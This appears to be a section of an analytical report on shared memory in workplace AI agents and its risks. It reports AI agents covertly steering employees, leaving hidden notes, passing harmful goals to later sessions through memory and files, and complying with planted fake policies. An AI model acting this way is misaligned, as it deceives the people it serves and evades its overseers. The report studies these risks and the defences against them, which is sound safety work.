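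The filter has gaps. When an automatic rule starts a Teammate, Asana by default applies the permissions of the rule's owner, who may see far more than the person whose action triggered the rule. If the Teammate then comments on a task, everyone with access to that task can read the comment. Adding a task to a project can also let more people see it, and Asana's access page lists a temporary exception that lets Teammates do this without approval.

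### Stores that several people's agents can write to

Claude Tag, Anthropic's version of Claude for Slack, comes closest to the pooled, writable memory that step 5 depends on. It was still in public beta in December 2026. Anyone in a channel can give Claude a task by mentioning it. Claude keeps channel notes, which it reads only in that channel, and workspace notes, which it reads in every channel of the company's Slack workspace, public or private. It can add to the workspace notes from any public channel but not from a private one, so information can't pass out of a private channel through memory.

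Anthropic lets anyone in a channel save, correct or delete the channel's notes by asking Claude, and Claude also saves facts without being asked. This gives Claude some control over how widely a fact is shared. If the sales employee mentions the late payment in a public channel, Claude may save it for that channel or for the whole workspace. Anthropic intends workspace notes for things like company-wide conventions, so a payment date would presumably stay in the sales channel. If Claude did save it as a workspace note, it could use the note to help the finance employee, even in a private finance channel.

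Claude can also search Slack messages, including those in public channels it has not joined, unless an administrator has restricted this. A search could therefore find the sales employee's original message even if Claude never made a note of it. If she had written to Claude in a one-to-one message, neither the shared notes nor a search would turn it up, because Claude keeps separate notes for each of those conversations.

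Anthropic narrowed these rules soon after launch. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, everything Claude saved in one public channel was available in all the others. When the company Pluto Security tested that version, it saved a harmless fact in one public channel, and Claude repeated it word for word to a different user who asked in another. By October, Anthropic had given each public channel its own notes and shared only the workspace notes across all of them, so less information is pooled by default.

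Developers who build agents with Claude Managed Agents make these choices themselves. A memory store is a folder of text files that the developer can attach to a session (one agent's run at a task). The agent can then read the store and, by default, write to it. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a session can have up to eight stores, and changes stay in sync across all the sessions that share a store. If a sales agent and a finance agent use the same store, the finance agent can read the new payment date as soon as the sales agent has saved it. Access depends on which stores the developer has attached, so the finance employee's own permissions don't affect it unless the developer builds them in.

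Developers can also make a store read-only. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a read-only store for the whole organisation and a writable one for each user. Agents would then share the company's standard procedures but could not use the common store to pass on what they had learned. According to the same announcement, the retailer Rakuten cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97% with memory that carries lessons from one session to the next. The figure comes from a customer, appears in a vendor's announcement and concerns mistakes in routine work, but it shows why a business might prefer a writable store.

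Who can write matters as much as who can read. Let $W$ be the set of people whose conversations can add to a store, and $R$ the set of people whose assistants can read it. If everyone in $W$ is also in $R$, the number of ways in which one person's information can reach another is

$$|W|\,(|R| - 1).$$

In a company of 200 people, the formula gives zero routes if each employee has a separate memory. If the company divides its staff among ten private channels of 20 people, each channel has $20 \times 19 = 380$ routes, for a total of 3,800. A store that everyone's conversations can add to has $200 \times 199 = 39{,}800$. If only five people can update the store and everyone else's assistants can read but not change it, the number falls to $5 \times 199 = 995$, and every route starts with someone the company has chosen.

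The table summarises the rules as of late 2026.

| Memory | Who can use it | Who can add to it | Boundary | Logs and controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | The employee | The employee | One account | Owner can switch it off for all |
| Claude, Team and Enterprise plans | The employee | The employee | One user | Administrators decide whether to offer it; the user can read and edit each file |
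| ChatGPT shared project | All members | All members, by chatting | One project | Enterprise administrators can allow it by group |
| OpenAI workspace agent in ChatGPT | The employee | The employee | One user of one agent | Log of memory reads, writes and deletions |
| OpenAI workspace agent in Slack | People using the agent in the channel | The same people | One channel | Same as in ChatGPT |
| Asana AI Teammate | People who can use the Teammate and see the source task | People who give it work or feedback | Permissions on the source task | Users can see which memories a run used or created |
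| Claude Tag, channel notes | People using Claude in the channel | The same people | One channel | Owners can read, edit and delete the files |
| Claude Tag, workspace notes | People using Claude in any channel | People using Claude in public channels | One Slack workspace | Same as for channel notes |
| Claude Managed Agents store | Any session with the store attached | Any such session, unless read-only | The sessions the developer chooses | Version history of every change |

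All of these boundaries fall inside one customer organisation, whose data providers keep apart from other customers'.

### Why permissions matter as well as memory

An agent can pass on a fact it has never stored if it can access the system that holds it. Suppose the sales employee records the late payment in the company's customer database, where the finance employee has no account. The finance employee asks a workspace agent in Slack about the customer. If the agent has its own login to the database, it can look up the date and tell him, even though it keeps separate memories for the sales channel and his channel.

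Agents in Slack usually have their own logins. In ChatGPT, a workspace agent can use the account of whoever is running it. Slack cannot interrupt a run to ask each person to sign in, so OpenAI has agents there use a shared connection for everyone in the channel. Sometimes this is an account created for the agent, but a builder can also connect a personal account, and colleagues may then be able to read the builder's data or act in the builder's name. OpenAI warns against connecting personal accounts and recommends giving agents only the access they need.

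Builders can also limit what an agent may request from a connected app, but this doesn't limit what the app sends back. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a permitted search may still return an email containing that word.

Anthropic adopted shared access deliberately. Its *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that borrowing one user's permissions makes little sense when several people direct the same task, or when Claude keeps working after they have all stopped. So Claude has its own accounts, and an administrator decides what it can reach in each channel. Someone without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow that. The security company Tenable, quoting Anthropic's documentation, points out that access an administrator attaches to a public channel extends to anyone who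 joins it.

Asana made the opposite choice. Its Teammates use the account of the person who triggers them, so the finance employee could not learn anything from the customer database unless he had his own account. Anthropic has since moved somewhat toward this approach. It says Claude can now use a member's own connected apps for that member's tasks in a channel, if the member consents. It also plans an optional check that would require both the channel and the person asking to have permission.

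Shared connections also change how influence accumulates. In a workplace, one administrator can give an agent access to a database on behalf of hundreds of colleagues, whereas a consumer assistant has to gain access from one user at a time. Good work in one team is then a reason to extend the agent's access elsewhere. Anthropic recommends that its customers start with generous access in a few channels, read the records of what Claude did, and extend the access where the work justifies it. Influence still accumulates this way, but a person approves each step, which makes the process much slower and more visible than the one Christiano feared.

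### What the company's own administrators can see

An employer can usually inspect shared memory, which makes covert steering harder than on a random web page. OpenAI's logs for workspace agents record each time an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory, along with its messages and its requests to connected apps. Almost all events appear within half an hour. Administrators can also get a record of every run and every change to an agent's configuration.

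Claude Tag's records are less complete. Owners can open the memory files, and Enterprise customers can read full transcripts if they have set up the necessary software connection. But Anthropic keeps no list of every action and who requested it. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Tag recorded every network call made with the agent's credentials. By December it described the export of those records in its documentation as "best effort" and warned that some requests might be missing. To trace an action, an administrator may have to compare the export with the logs of the connected service. Anthropic says memory and transcripts do not expire automatically during the beta.

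In Managed Agents, every change creates a new version that shows which session made it. Anthropic keeps old versions for at least 30 days, so a developer can find when a false or manipulative note first appeared and restore the earlier text. Asana shows users which memories a Teammate received for a run, so an employee who gets a strange report can look for its cause without asking an administrator.

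Logs are most useful to somebody who already suspects a problem. A note that managers respond well to cost comparisons looks like ordinary advice. To recognise it as part of an attempt to steer people, a reviewer would have to know the agent's aim or notice a pattern across many notes and conversations. Only an Owner can check the files directly. Ordinary channel members can ask Claude to list what it has saved, but then they rely on the agent whose behaviour is in question.

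The separation between stores can also fail if a customer sets up the software badly. Companies can run Claude Tag sessions on their own computers, and Anthropic warns that if these sessions share a disk, they can read and change each other's copies of memory, even across channels.

### Which products make steering possible

Suppose an agent is trying to get employees to approve a software purchase and can use one of two arguments. To steer them, it has to use one employee's response when it talks to the next.

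Personal memory in ChatGPT Business and in Claude does not let an agent compare results across employees. Neither does a workspace agent's memory when people run the agent in ChatGPT, nor Copilot's memory if the secondary report is accurate. The agent could still adapt to each employee separately, but to compare them it would need something else, such as a shared document it can write to or a colleague who edits its instructions.

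A shared project, a workspace agent in Slack and a private channel in Claude Tag make steering possible within one group. The agent could learn faster in a larger group. By the second section's formula, it needs about 770 trials to detect a ten-point difference in success rates and 19,600 to detect a two-point one. In a channel of 30 people, with one relevant conversation per person each working day, that would take 26 working days for the larger difference and more than two and a half years for the smaller one. Few people discuss a software purchase every day, so both would take much longer.

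Claude Tag's workspace notes and a writable store in Managed Agents make it possible across a whole organisation. With 1,000 employees and the same rate of conversation, finding even the smaller difference would take only about 20 working days. Anthropic says memory is for stable facts and advises against keeping a running log of events in it, but the agent would need only a short note with two running totals. An Asana Teammate falls between these cases because it could use results from any task the current employee is allowed to see, which would be nearly all tasks in a company that keeps most of them public.

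The designs allow these possibilities, but the vendors' documents contain no example of an agent keeping such a tally. A company can prevent most of them by making its shared store read-only, though it would then lose the automatic learning that the vendors are selling.

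## What experiments on shared memory show

Vendors argue that an agent with a writable shared store can use what it learns from one employee to serve the next one better. Experiments published in 2026 test that claim. They also show that a shared store can pass on other people's preferences and secrets, as well as false rules and harmful goals. The results bear on step 3 of the argument, because an agent that gained little from pooled records in ordinary work would probably gain little from them when trying to influence people. But the researchers counted correct clicks, wrong answers, leaked facts and forbidden actions, mostly with fictional users, and did not directly measure influence over people.

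### What pooled experience adds

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a memory system called ShareMem for organisations in which each employee has a separate agent. After a task, a language model updates that employee's list of experiences, which are short descriptions of how to do something. It is instructed to leave out personal details and note which preferences an agent should check. A second model decides whether the change belongs in a pool that all the agents can read. For each new task, ShareMem picks up to five experiences in total from the employee's list and the pool. The agent can look up its own user's preferences but nobody else's. For example, a finance employee's agent might learn from the pool that a forecast should allow for late payments and that the currency matters, and then find his currency in his stored preferences.

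The pool helped most with web navigation. The researchers divided 252 tasks on recorded web pages among 20 simulated users, so that each user's tasks were on sites that were new to that user but familiar to another. The model Qwen 3.6-27B got 36.9% of steps right without memory, 43.1% with its own user's experiences and 47.2% when it could also use the pool. Across the four models tested, the pool added 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. It added 1.3 to 2.5 points in simulated services such as delivery and travel, and 0.2 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale in coding.

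These gains shrank as the user's own store covered more of the tasks. The pool added only 1.3 points for Qwen when about half the web tasks concerned sites the user already had experience with, and nothing when nearly all of them did. This fits the earlier calculation about the two bank messages, in which separate memory mostly delayed learning. An agent with one user's history can learn much of what it would have learned from the pool, provided that user gives it enough similar work.

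A pool can also spread poor lessons. When the researchers built the memories from the agents' own attempts, including failed ones, instead of human demonstrations, ShareMem's lead over separate memories fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. Collecting more lessons didn't help either. In the coding tests, the model that edited the pool reduced it to 40, 17 and 1 entries in three trials. Pools that only grew reached more than 460 entries each, and agents using them did worse.

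ShareMem would need little modification to steer people. In the service tasks, the software learned only from attempts that earned full marks. If full marks meant that an employee had approved a purchase, the pool would collect whatever had led to approvals. Keeping preferences separate would not stop this, because "start with a cost comparison" is a lesson about how to do something, not a preference. It is much less clear how well this would work, since an argument that persuades one manager may annoy another, whereas the right button on a website is the same for everyone. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, pooled conversations helped the most heavily trained models very little.

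### One person's habits in another person's work

Hu and colleagues also tried letting agents see other users' preferences. The software labelled each preference with its owner, reserved seven of ten places for the current user and told the agent to give that user priority. In the service tasks, this setup did worse on average than ShareMem for all four models. Among failures in which the agent had seen other people's preferences, it had followed somebody else's preference and failed partly for that reason in 3.5% of 6,809 service tasks and 3.4% of 4,904 coding tasks. The rate for coding failures ranged from 0.3% for DeepSeek's model to 10.7% for Google's Gemma. The researchers counted a case only when a model checking the evidence reached the same verdict three times, so they may have missed some.

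*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital employee who asks how many patients there were last year and explains that she means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. Another employee later asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number. Neither did anything wrong, and the second has no reason to suspect that a colleague's definition affected the answer. This kind of mix-up was much more common when researchers deliberately chose tasks that invited it.

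The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each sensible for the person who introduced it. They tested the conventions on an agent that queries two hospital databases and saves its past solutions, and on a simulated Slack assistant that keeps one conversation history for all users. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent could solve without it. With the convention in the shared record, the agent failed 60% of the time on one hospital database, 71% on the other and 57% in Slack. In one Slack case, a user had agreed that messages containing links should not count as activity. When another user later asked for a ranking by total messages, the agent left out messages containing links.

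All the tests used GPT-4o, an older model, and the researchers chose later tasks related to the conventions, so the failure rates are far higher than an ordinary office should expect. If one later task in a hundred were related to a stored convention, a 60% failure rate would affect six tasks in a thousand. But employees would miss many of these errors. In the database with the higher failure rate, 98% of the failures were wrong answers without any warning. In the other, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which an employee would notice.

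The misplaced conventions have a small total influence on an organisation. One employee's definition affects colleagues' reports and perhaps their decisions, although nobody intended this. The employee supplies the definition, and the agent only spreads it.

Yang and colleagues had a model clean each record before saving it, removing personal conventions and keeping the reusable part. This reduced failures in Slack from 57% to 6%. In the hospital databases, failures fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the agent also saved program code. The model could remove the sentence about the past 12 months, but the saved code still counted that way.

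### Secrets in a common store

An agent with a shared store must also withhold some of what it remembers. *GATEMEM* (2026) tests this with 91 fictional histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. The average history has 13 people and 223 entries, in which facts and permissions change and people ask the agent to forget things. Across the histories, people ask the agent 2,218 questions. Some come from people entitled to an answer, some from people who are not, and some try to recover information the agent should have forgotten. The agent is told who is asking and what the access rules are, but has to apply the rules itself.

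The benchmark combines three rates. Let $U$ be the share of legitimate questions answered fully, $A$ the share of access tests failed and $F$ the share of forgetting tests failed. The score is

$$U(1-A)(1-F),$$

so an agent cannot do well by refusing everyone or by telling everyone everything. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 with three kinds of memory. The first puts the whole history into the model's context. The second retrieves selected entries together with the access rules. The third uses Mem0, a dedicated memory system.

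| Setting | Memory | Legitimate questions answered | Access tests failed | Forgetting tests failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Whole history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1 |
| Medical | Retrieval with rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8 |
| Medical | Mem0 | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% | 25.8 |
| Office | Whole history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| Office | Retrieval with rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0 |
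| Office | Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8 |

None of the six models did well on all three measures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most consistent, scoring 68 to 71 in every setting when it had the whole history. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small older model, answered 88% of legitimate office questions but failed 69% of the access tests. Some agents gave the secret away in a reply that was meant to protect it. Asked whether a patient's chart came from dermatology or a sexual-health clinic, one agent gave a censored answer that still identified the clinic. The questions target weak points, so the failure rates don't measure how often an agent would leak something in normal use.

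Leaks like these are only loosely related to the power of a go-between. In the example of the flat, an assistant could use the man's deadline in its advice to the woman without mentioning it. GateMem checks whether the reply discloses a protected fact, so an agent might pass every test and still use one person's secret in advice to another.

Software can enforce access to memories more reliably than a model's judgment can, provided its ownership records are correct. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which a search over all users' memories returned one user's entries to another. Splitting the store by user blocked this, as did filtering the search by owner or checking each result's owner before the agent could use it.

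Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, applied a fixed rule of this kind to a different problem, how several specialised agents share information about one user. When they made all memories private to the agents that wrote them, no private memory reached another agent in 450 trials. During development, however, confusing an agent's identifier with a user's mixed up different users' memories when several trials ran at once, so per-user memory also depends on keeping such identifiers distinct.

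A model may also have to decide which memories to share. In *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a model labels each new memory public or private, and the software retrieves private ones only for their owner. On 672 synthetic interactions from 93 fictional users, 96.0% of the labels were correct. At that rate, eight of an employee's 200 memories would have the wrong label. Some would be harmless facts hidden from colleagues who could use them, and others would be private facts that the software would offer to everyone.

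### Documents that turn into rules

An agent may treat a document in a shared store as an instruction from its employer. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting fake company policies into the store of a simulated group of three agents handling financial or medical information. The policies called for something forbidden, such as including customers' identification numbers in a report to the board. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the agents cited the document as an authority in their reasoning and complied. The researchers' measure of safe behaviour fell to 19% of its starting level within five simulated sessions and stayed there through the twentieth.

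The researchers designed the documents for an attack and made them look legitimate, so the experiment does not show how often false rules would arise by accident. The store served several agents over successive sessions, but the experiment did not compare different human users. It still shows why an outsider might prefer a shared store to many separate ones. The companies that Microsoft caught planting recommendations had to get each person to click a button, whereas a single document uploaded to a shared store can reach everyone whose agent retrieves it.

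The source of the behaviour was also hard to identify. An existing tool for tracing failures attributed all 64 cases of confirmed harm to the model. A company relying on this result would retrain or replace the model and leave the document in the store, where the next model would retrieve it. Ahad and colleagues blocked 107 of 110 attacks by having the software attach a trust label to each document on entry and keep that label for later sessions.

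The agents in this experiment had no harmful aim; they thought they were following company rules. Shared memory can also pass on bias that nobody planted. Das and colleagues cite a study in which agents absorbed an evaluator's bias in one session and passed it to later agents through shared memory, even when the software had preserved the memories perfectly.

### Whether aims spread through memory

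Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that even a rare long-term goal may spread through memory, because an AI instance with such a goal has a reason to pass it on. An instance whose only goal is to finish its current task has little reason to write that goal down. Even if only one session in 100,000 developed a long-term goal, its notes might be the only ones in the store written to persuade later instances to adopt any goal.

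How far the goal spreads depends on who reads the note. Suppose $n$ later sessions read it and a fraction $a$ of them adopt the goal. On average the note then creates

$$c = na$$

further sessions with that goal. If an employee uses the agent ten times a day, about 300 sessions will read a note in that employee's own store over a 30-day month. With $a$ at one in a thousand, $c$ is 0.3, and the goal will probably reach nobody else. If 1,000 employees share the store, $n$ is 300,000 and $c$ is 300. The note does not even need copying, since it stays where everybody's sessions will read it.

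Mallen called the risk speculative. One reply to his argument is that selection among text memories is much weaker than selection in training. Training changes the weights after each batch of attempts, so even a small advantage can add up. A note survives only if later instances read it, accept it and keep it, and each of those instances starts from weights that the developer trained for other purposes. Memory software may also merge or delete notes. The model that edited ShareMem's pool kept very few entries, and it might have dropped an odd remark about long-term goals.

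This reply makes it seem unlikely that increasingly well-adapted notes would slowly take over the store. But a goal might not need that much selection, because a single note that was persuasive enough from the start would only have to survive. An October 2026 experiment tested whether a note could survive.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, wrote 20 scenarios, each with two sessions. In the first session, the system prompt gave an agent a harmful or unwanted goal. The agent lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to act on it, but could write to memory. In the second, an agent with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task read that memory and was able to take the action. In one scenario, an assistant's goal was to soften a user's emails "to protect them from themselves", although she had asked it to send her exact words. A run counted as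 a success if the first agent recorded the goal and the second carried it out.

This happened in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt gave it an explicit goal, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the agent valued and how it behaved. Both figures pool ten models. An eleventh, Claude Fable 5, also passed on goals, but its provider's safeguards blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios. With explicit goals, the rates ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without them, the rates ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second agent acted on clearly harmful goals less often than on the others, at 48% compared with 68% when the goals were explicit.

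The same agents never pursued the goals when the first session had a neutral prompt. Das and colleagues searched for prompts that would produce the behaviour, and they claim only that it can happen. Mallen's argument starts with a model developing such a goal by itself, and the experiment does not measure how often that occurs. It also tests a sequence of sessions with one store, not a population of users, and a second agent could succeed without passing the goal on. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate $c$.

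The experiments do provide some evidence about whether a goal survives in shared memory. In ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the last. In eight of the combinations, these sessions added a good deal of other material to memory. The goal remained about as effective in five of those eight, including the one about softened emails, but failed in the three most harmful. In two of those three, an agent in an intervening session recognised the note as suspicious, and in the third the note became less effective as other text accumulated. The design favoured survival, however, because the intervening sessions could add to memory but not delete anything. In ordinary use, a user who opened the store and noticed the instruction could remove it.

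Agents' own records seem to mislead them more easily than other agents' arguments do. Das and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment on "mind viruses", ideas that spread when one agent persuades another to adopt them. In that experiment, a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune to them. A note in an agent's own memory looks like something it already decided or learned, so the agent may have less reason to question it.

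Outside this experiment, there are a few related cases. According to Das and colleagues, an early version of Claude left hidden notes for future instances, and OpenAI's models wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries that let them continue long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that misaligned goals had persisted through similar summaries during a cybersecurity test. These cases make it more plausible that models would use memory this way, but they involve one line of work continuing over time, not a goal spreading from one person's assistant to another's.

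### What separate stores and resets would limit

Separate stores limit how many people one bad note can affect, and resets limit how long it lasts. Suppose again that 1,000 employees each have ten sessions a day, and that one session in ten million leaves a harmful note that every later reader follows. Such a note will appear in about 3% of 30-day months, whether or not the employees share a store. If the company clears every store at the end of the month, a note will last about 15 days on average.

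| Arrangement | Sessions affected by one note | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, monthly reset | 150,000 | 4,500 |
| Shared store, weekly reset | 35,000 | 1,050 |
| Separate stores, monthly reset | 150 | 4.5 |

The rate at which harmful notes appear is invented, but changing it scales every monthly average by the same factor. Splitting the store reduces the damage a thousandfold because each note reaches one employee instead of a thousand. Weekly resets reduce it by a factor of about four. Resets are still useful when a store has to be shared, because they also remove notes that nobody has noticed.

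Resets would also make steering harder. With a reset every five working days, the agent promoting a software purchase to 1,000 employees could compare only 5,000 conversations before losing its tally, enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points between its two arguments. In a group of 30 people, it could compare only 150 conversations, and the difference would have to be about 23 points for the agent to detect it. The agent could still use whichever argument was ahead, but it would have to restart its tally each week.

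Companies would also lose some useful learning. ShareMem's results suggest that they would lose little with separate stores when employees already have experience of the tasks they do, and more when employees often face tasks that only a colleague has done. A company could recover some of this learning by having a person review useful lessons and copy them into a read-only shared store. Resets could keep these approved lessons and clear only what the agents had written.

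Both measures work only if they cover the places where agents can leave information. Das and colleagues compared defences in 156 combinations of model and scenario. With ordinary memory, agents acted on harmful goals in 71% of runs. Having another model inspect each note reduced this to 34%. Removing the memory tools reduced it to 11% rather than zero, because some agents wrote the goal in a file and later agents found it. If a company cleared its agents' memory but let them keep working in the same folders, they could still pass on harmful goals through files.

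Files can also connect people whose assistants have separate memories. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies an attack in which harmful content moves between users' independent assistants only in files that the users create and exchange. This is less reliable than spreading content through a shared memory store, because one user has to send the file and another user's assistant has to open it. In an earlier study that the paper cites, researchers tried something similar with social media posts, and the content did not spread a second time.

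A separate store doesn't protect the person it belongs to either. The survey of memory security describes a loop in which an agent assumes something about a user, the user's reply seems to confirm it, and the software reinforces that assumption in memory. The loop would strengthen whatever influence the assistant has over that user. Resetting the memory would interrupt the loop, but the user would also lose the memories that made the assistant useful.

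Das and colleagues found that if a company suspects a harmful aim and replaces the model but keeps the memory store, the problem can remain. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in a note from its own predecessor in 2 of 8 runs, and in all 8 when the note came from Gemini 3.6 Flash. Clearing the store but keeping the model would leave any aim learned in training in the weights. The company would have to replace the model, clear the store, and search its shared files.

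## From one organisation to many

According to step 5 of the argument, workplace products remove the limit on influence because they pool what assistants learn from many employees. But each pool described so far covers only one customer, and the argument is about influence over a society, which contains many customers.

### How providers keep customers apart

Providers of business software call each customer a tenant. Many tenants usually share the same computers and the same model, so the provider's software has to label each record with its tenant and refuse requests for it from other tenants' accounts. OpenAI runs workspace agents inside one customer's workspace, under the identity, role and app controls that the customer's administrators already manage. Other tenants' records stay out of an instance's context, but all tenants still share $\theta$, the model's weights.

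This separation sometimes fails. In June 2025 Asana told customers about a fault in a server that connected its records to outside AI models. The fault could have exposed some of one organisation's information to users at another, and Asana took the server offline while it fixed the problem. A leak like this can seriously harm the company whose data escapes, but it would be a poor way for an AI to build influence because neither side can choose what leaks or who receives it.

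### What crosses between customers by design

When a provider replaces its model, every customer organisation gets the new weights. OpenAI doesn't train on business data by default, so its new weights contain little learned from other companies' use of the model.

Providers also learn how customers use their products. OpenAI charges for workspace agents in credits, and the cost of a run depends on how much text the agent processes and whether it uses tools or search. OpenAI has to measure this for all its customers to bill them. It could therefore learn, without reading any messages, which kinds of agents companies keep using, and design the next version accordingly.

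Agents at different companies may also deal with each other directly. Suppose the customer with the late £200,000 payment has an agent that handles its bills, and that agent writes to the sales employee's assistant to ask for more time. Both companies now hold a copy of the message. If the assistant saves a note that this customer always pays after a second reminder, it has stored information from another tenant's agent without breaking any rule about tenants. Each company learns only what the other's agent reveals, and companies negotiating over a payment have good reason to reveal little.

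A supplier that serves many companies can pool many more records, because its clients hand them over voluntarily. Economists have measured this best in rental-pricing software, discussed below.

### What one assistant could gain inside a company

Suppose a company of 1,000 people uses one assistant that keeps notes for the whole workspace and has its own login to most systems. After a year it would have a good record of who knows what, including which engineer people ask about billing faults, and of whose objections a manager takes seriously. Few employees have such a complete picture, so the assistant would be well placed to act as a go-between.

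It would also write many of the summaries that managers read in place of the original reports. Imagine that reports contain equal numbers of points for and against a project, and that the assistant keeps 55% of the favourable points and 45% of the unfavourable ones each time it summarises. After four layers of management, each summarising the summaries below, the ratio of favourable to unfavourable points is

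$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^4 \approx 2.2,$$

so about 69% of what reaches the top is favourable. Shared memory isn't needed for this, because the same weights write the summary at every layer.

A company can come to depend more on the assistant as it gives the assistant more permissions. If employees stop keeping their own records, the assistant's notes may become the only account of why the company does things a certain way. The assistant would then be hard to remove, even if somebody had good reason to distrust it.

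Administrators have several ways to limit this. With OpenAI's agents, they can decide separately who may use agents, build them, and publish ones that use shared connections. They can also see which agents exist, and unpublish or delete any of them. OpenAI advises customers to agree on review, rollback and incident response before widely deploying agents that can change outside systems. But deleting an agent becomes harder to consider as more of the company's work depends on it.

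Colleagues can also check a summary against the original. If the assistant left a serious problem out of each of 100 summaries and managers checked one in twenty at random, they would have a 99% chance of checking at least one of them. A slight lean is much harder to catch. By the standard used earlier for comparing messages, a reviewer would need about 780 points from first-layer summaries to tell a 55–45 split from an even one.

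### Whether agents keep one another honest

A company might instead ask other agents to check the assistant's work, which costs less than asking people. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well groups of agents hold to a developer's standards. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a group of agents with different roles and a common goal. In the main experiments, all the agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.1.

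In ten tasks, agents wrote consultancy proposals, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, in situations where American regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. The agents worked as managers, specialists and interns, and emailed one another. In the other two tasks, agents divided up the work of writing software and approved each other's code. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views on average. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

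The groups did better on business goals and worse on ethics. On a seven-point scale adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more tasks, but it was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups also judged the groups' proposals less ethical.

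Transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split each task into narrow pieces, and an agent preparing a financial projection rarely considered whether the plan was right. When agents did object by email, the others didn't answer and left them out of later messages. In the software team, one agent devised a strategy that spread as much misinformation as possible. The agent reviewing it had written a more balanced program but approved the strategy.

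The result depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and hospital tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. With OpenAI's models, Shen and colleagues found little or no gap in most scenarios. Groups of GPT-5-Mini agents did worse at business than a single agent because they struggled with basics such as formatting an email.

None of these agents was seeking influence, so the experiment did not directly test whether a group would help an agent that was. It does show that adding a reviewer may achieve very little when the reviewer is another copy of the same model. Like the ethical concerns, a hidden aim that appeared only in the manager's context might get lost when the manager divided up the work, though an aim in the model's weights would not.

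### One supplier advising many landlords

RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Its clients are separate organisations that compete for the same tenants, much as an AI provider's customers may compete with each other. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates that by the end of 2019 landlords used pricing software for about 30% of rented homes in buildings with at least 20 units.

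A company that supplies pricing software to several landlords might push up rents by using one landlord's private data to advise another. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, shows that a supplier can also affect prices through how it designs the software. In his model, the supplier designs the software to earn as much as possible from licence fees, knowing that competitors may both use it. The software cannot take account of whether a rival also uses it, and the supplier does not need to use one client's records to advise another.

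A simple version uses the demand formula in Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*. Let the number of flats a landlord rents out be

$$q = a - bp + dP,$$

where $p$ is the landlord's rent, $P$ is the average rent that rivals charge, and $a$ is the strength of demand, with mean $\mu$. Assume that $b > d > 0$ and that costs are zero. If each landlord had software of its own, competition would lead to a rent of $a/(2b-d)$. Now suppose all landlords license the same software and follow its advice. The most the supplier can charge is the difference between what a subscriber earns and what a landlord would earn by cancelling and setting one fixed rent. The design that maximises this fee is

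$$p(a) = \frac{\mu}{2b-d} + \frac{a-\mu}{2(b-d)}.$$

The average rent is the same as under competition, but rents respond more strongly to demand, because $2(b-d)$ is smaller than $2b-d$. The table assumes $b=2$, $d=1$, and demand equally likely to be 2,700 or 3,300. All amounts are in dollars a month.

| How landlords set rents | Rent when demand is weak | Rent when demand is strong | Landlord's average income |
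|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Each landlord's own software | 900 | 1,100 | 2,020,000 |
| The common supplier's software | 850 | 1,150 | 2,022,500 |

Tenants lose overall with the common supplier, even though the average rent doesn't change. More people rent when demand is strong, so more of them pay the extra 50 dollars than save it when demand is weak.

The supplier would gain nothing by raising every rent. If it added 100 dollars to each, subscribers would earn about 2,112,500 dollars, but a landlord who cancelled and undercut them would earn 2,101,250. The most the supplier could charge for a subscription would therefore fall from 22,500 dollars to 11,250.

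Landlords would also be tempted to ignore the advice. When demand is strong and everyone else charges 1,150, a landlord earns the most by charging 1,112.50. Harrington and Ortner show that the supplier can get clients to follow its advice by threatening to withdraw its service. They too find no increase in the average price. They disclose that a defendant in a lawsuit over pricing software once retained Harrington, though nobody connected with that lawsuit funded the paper.

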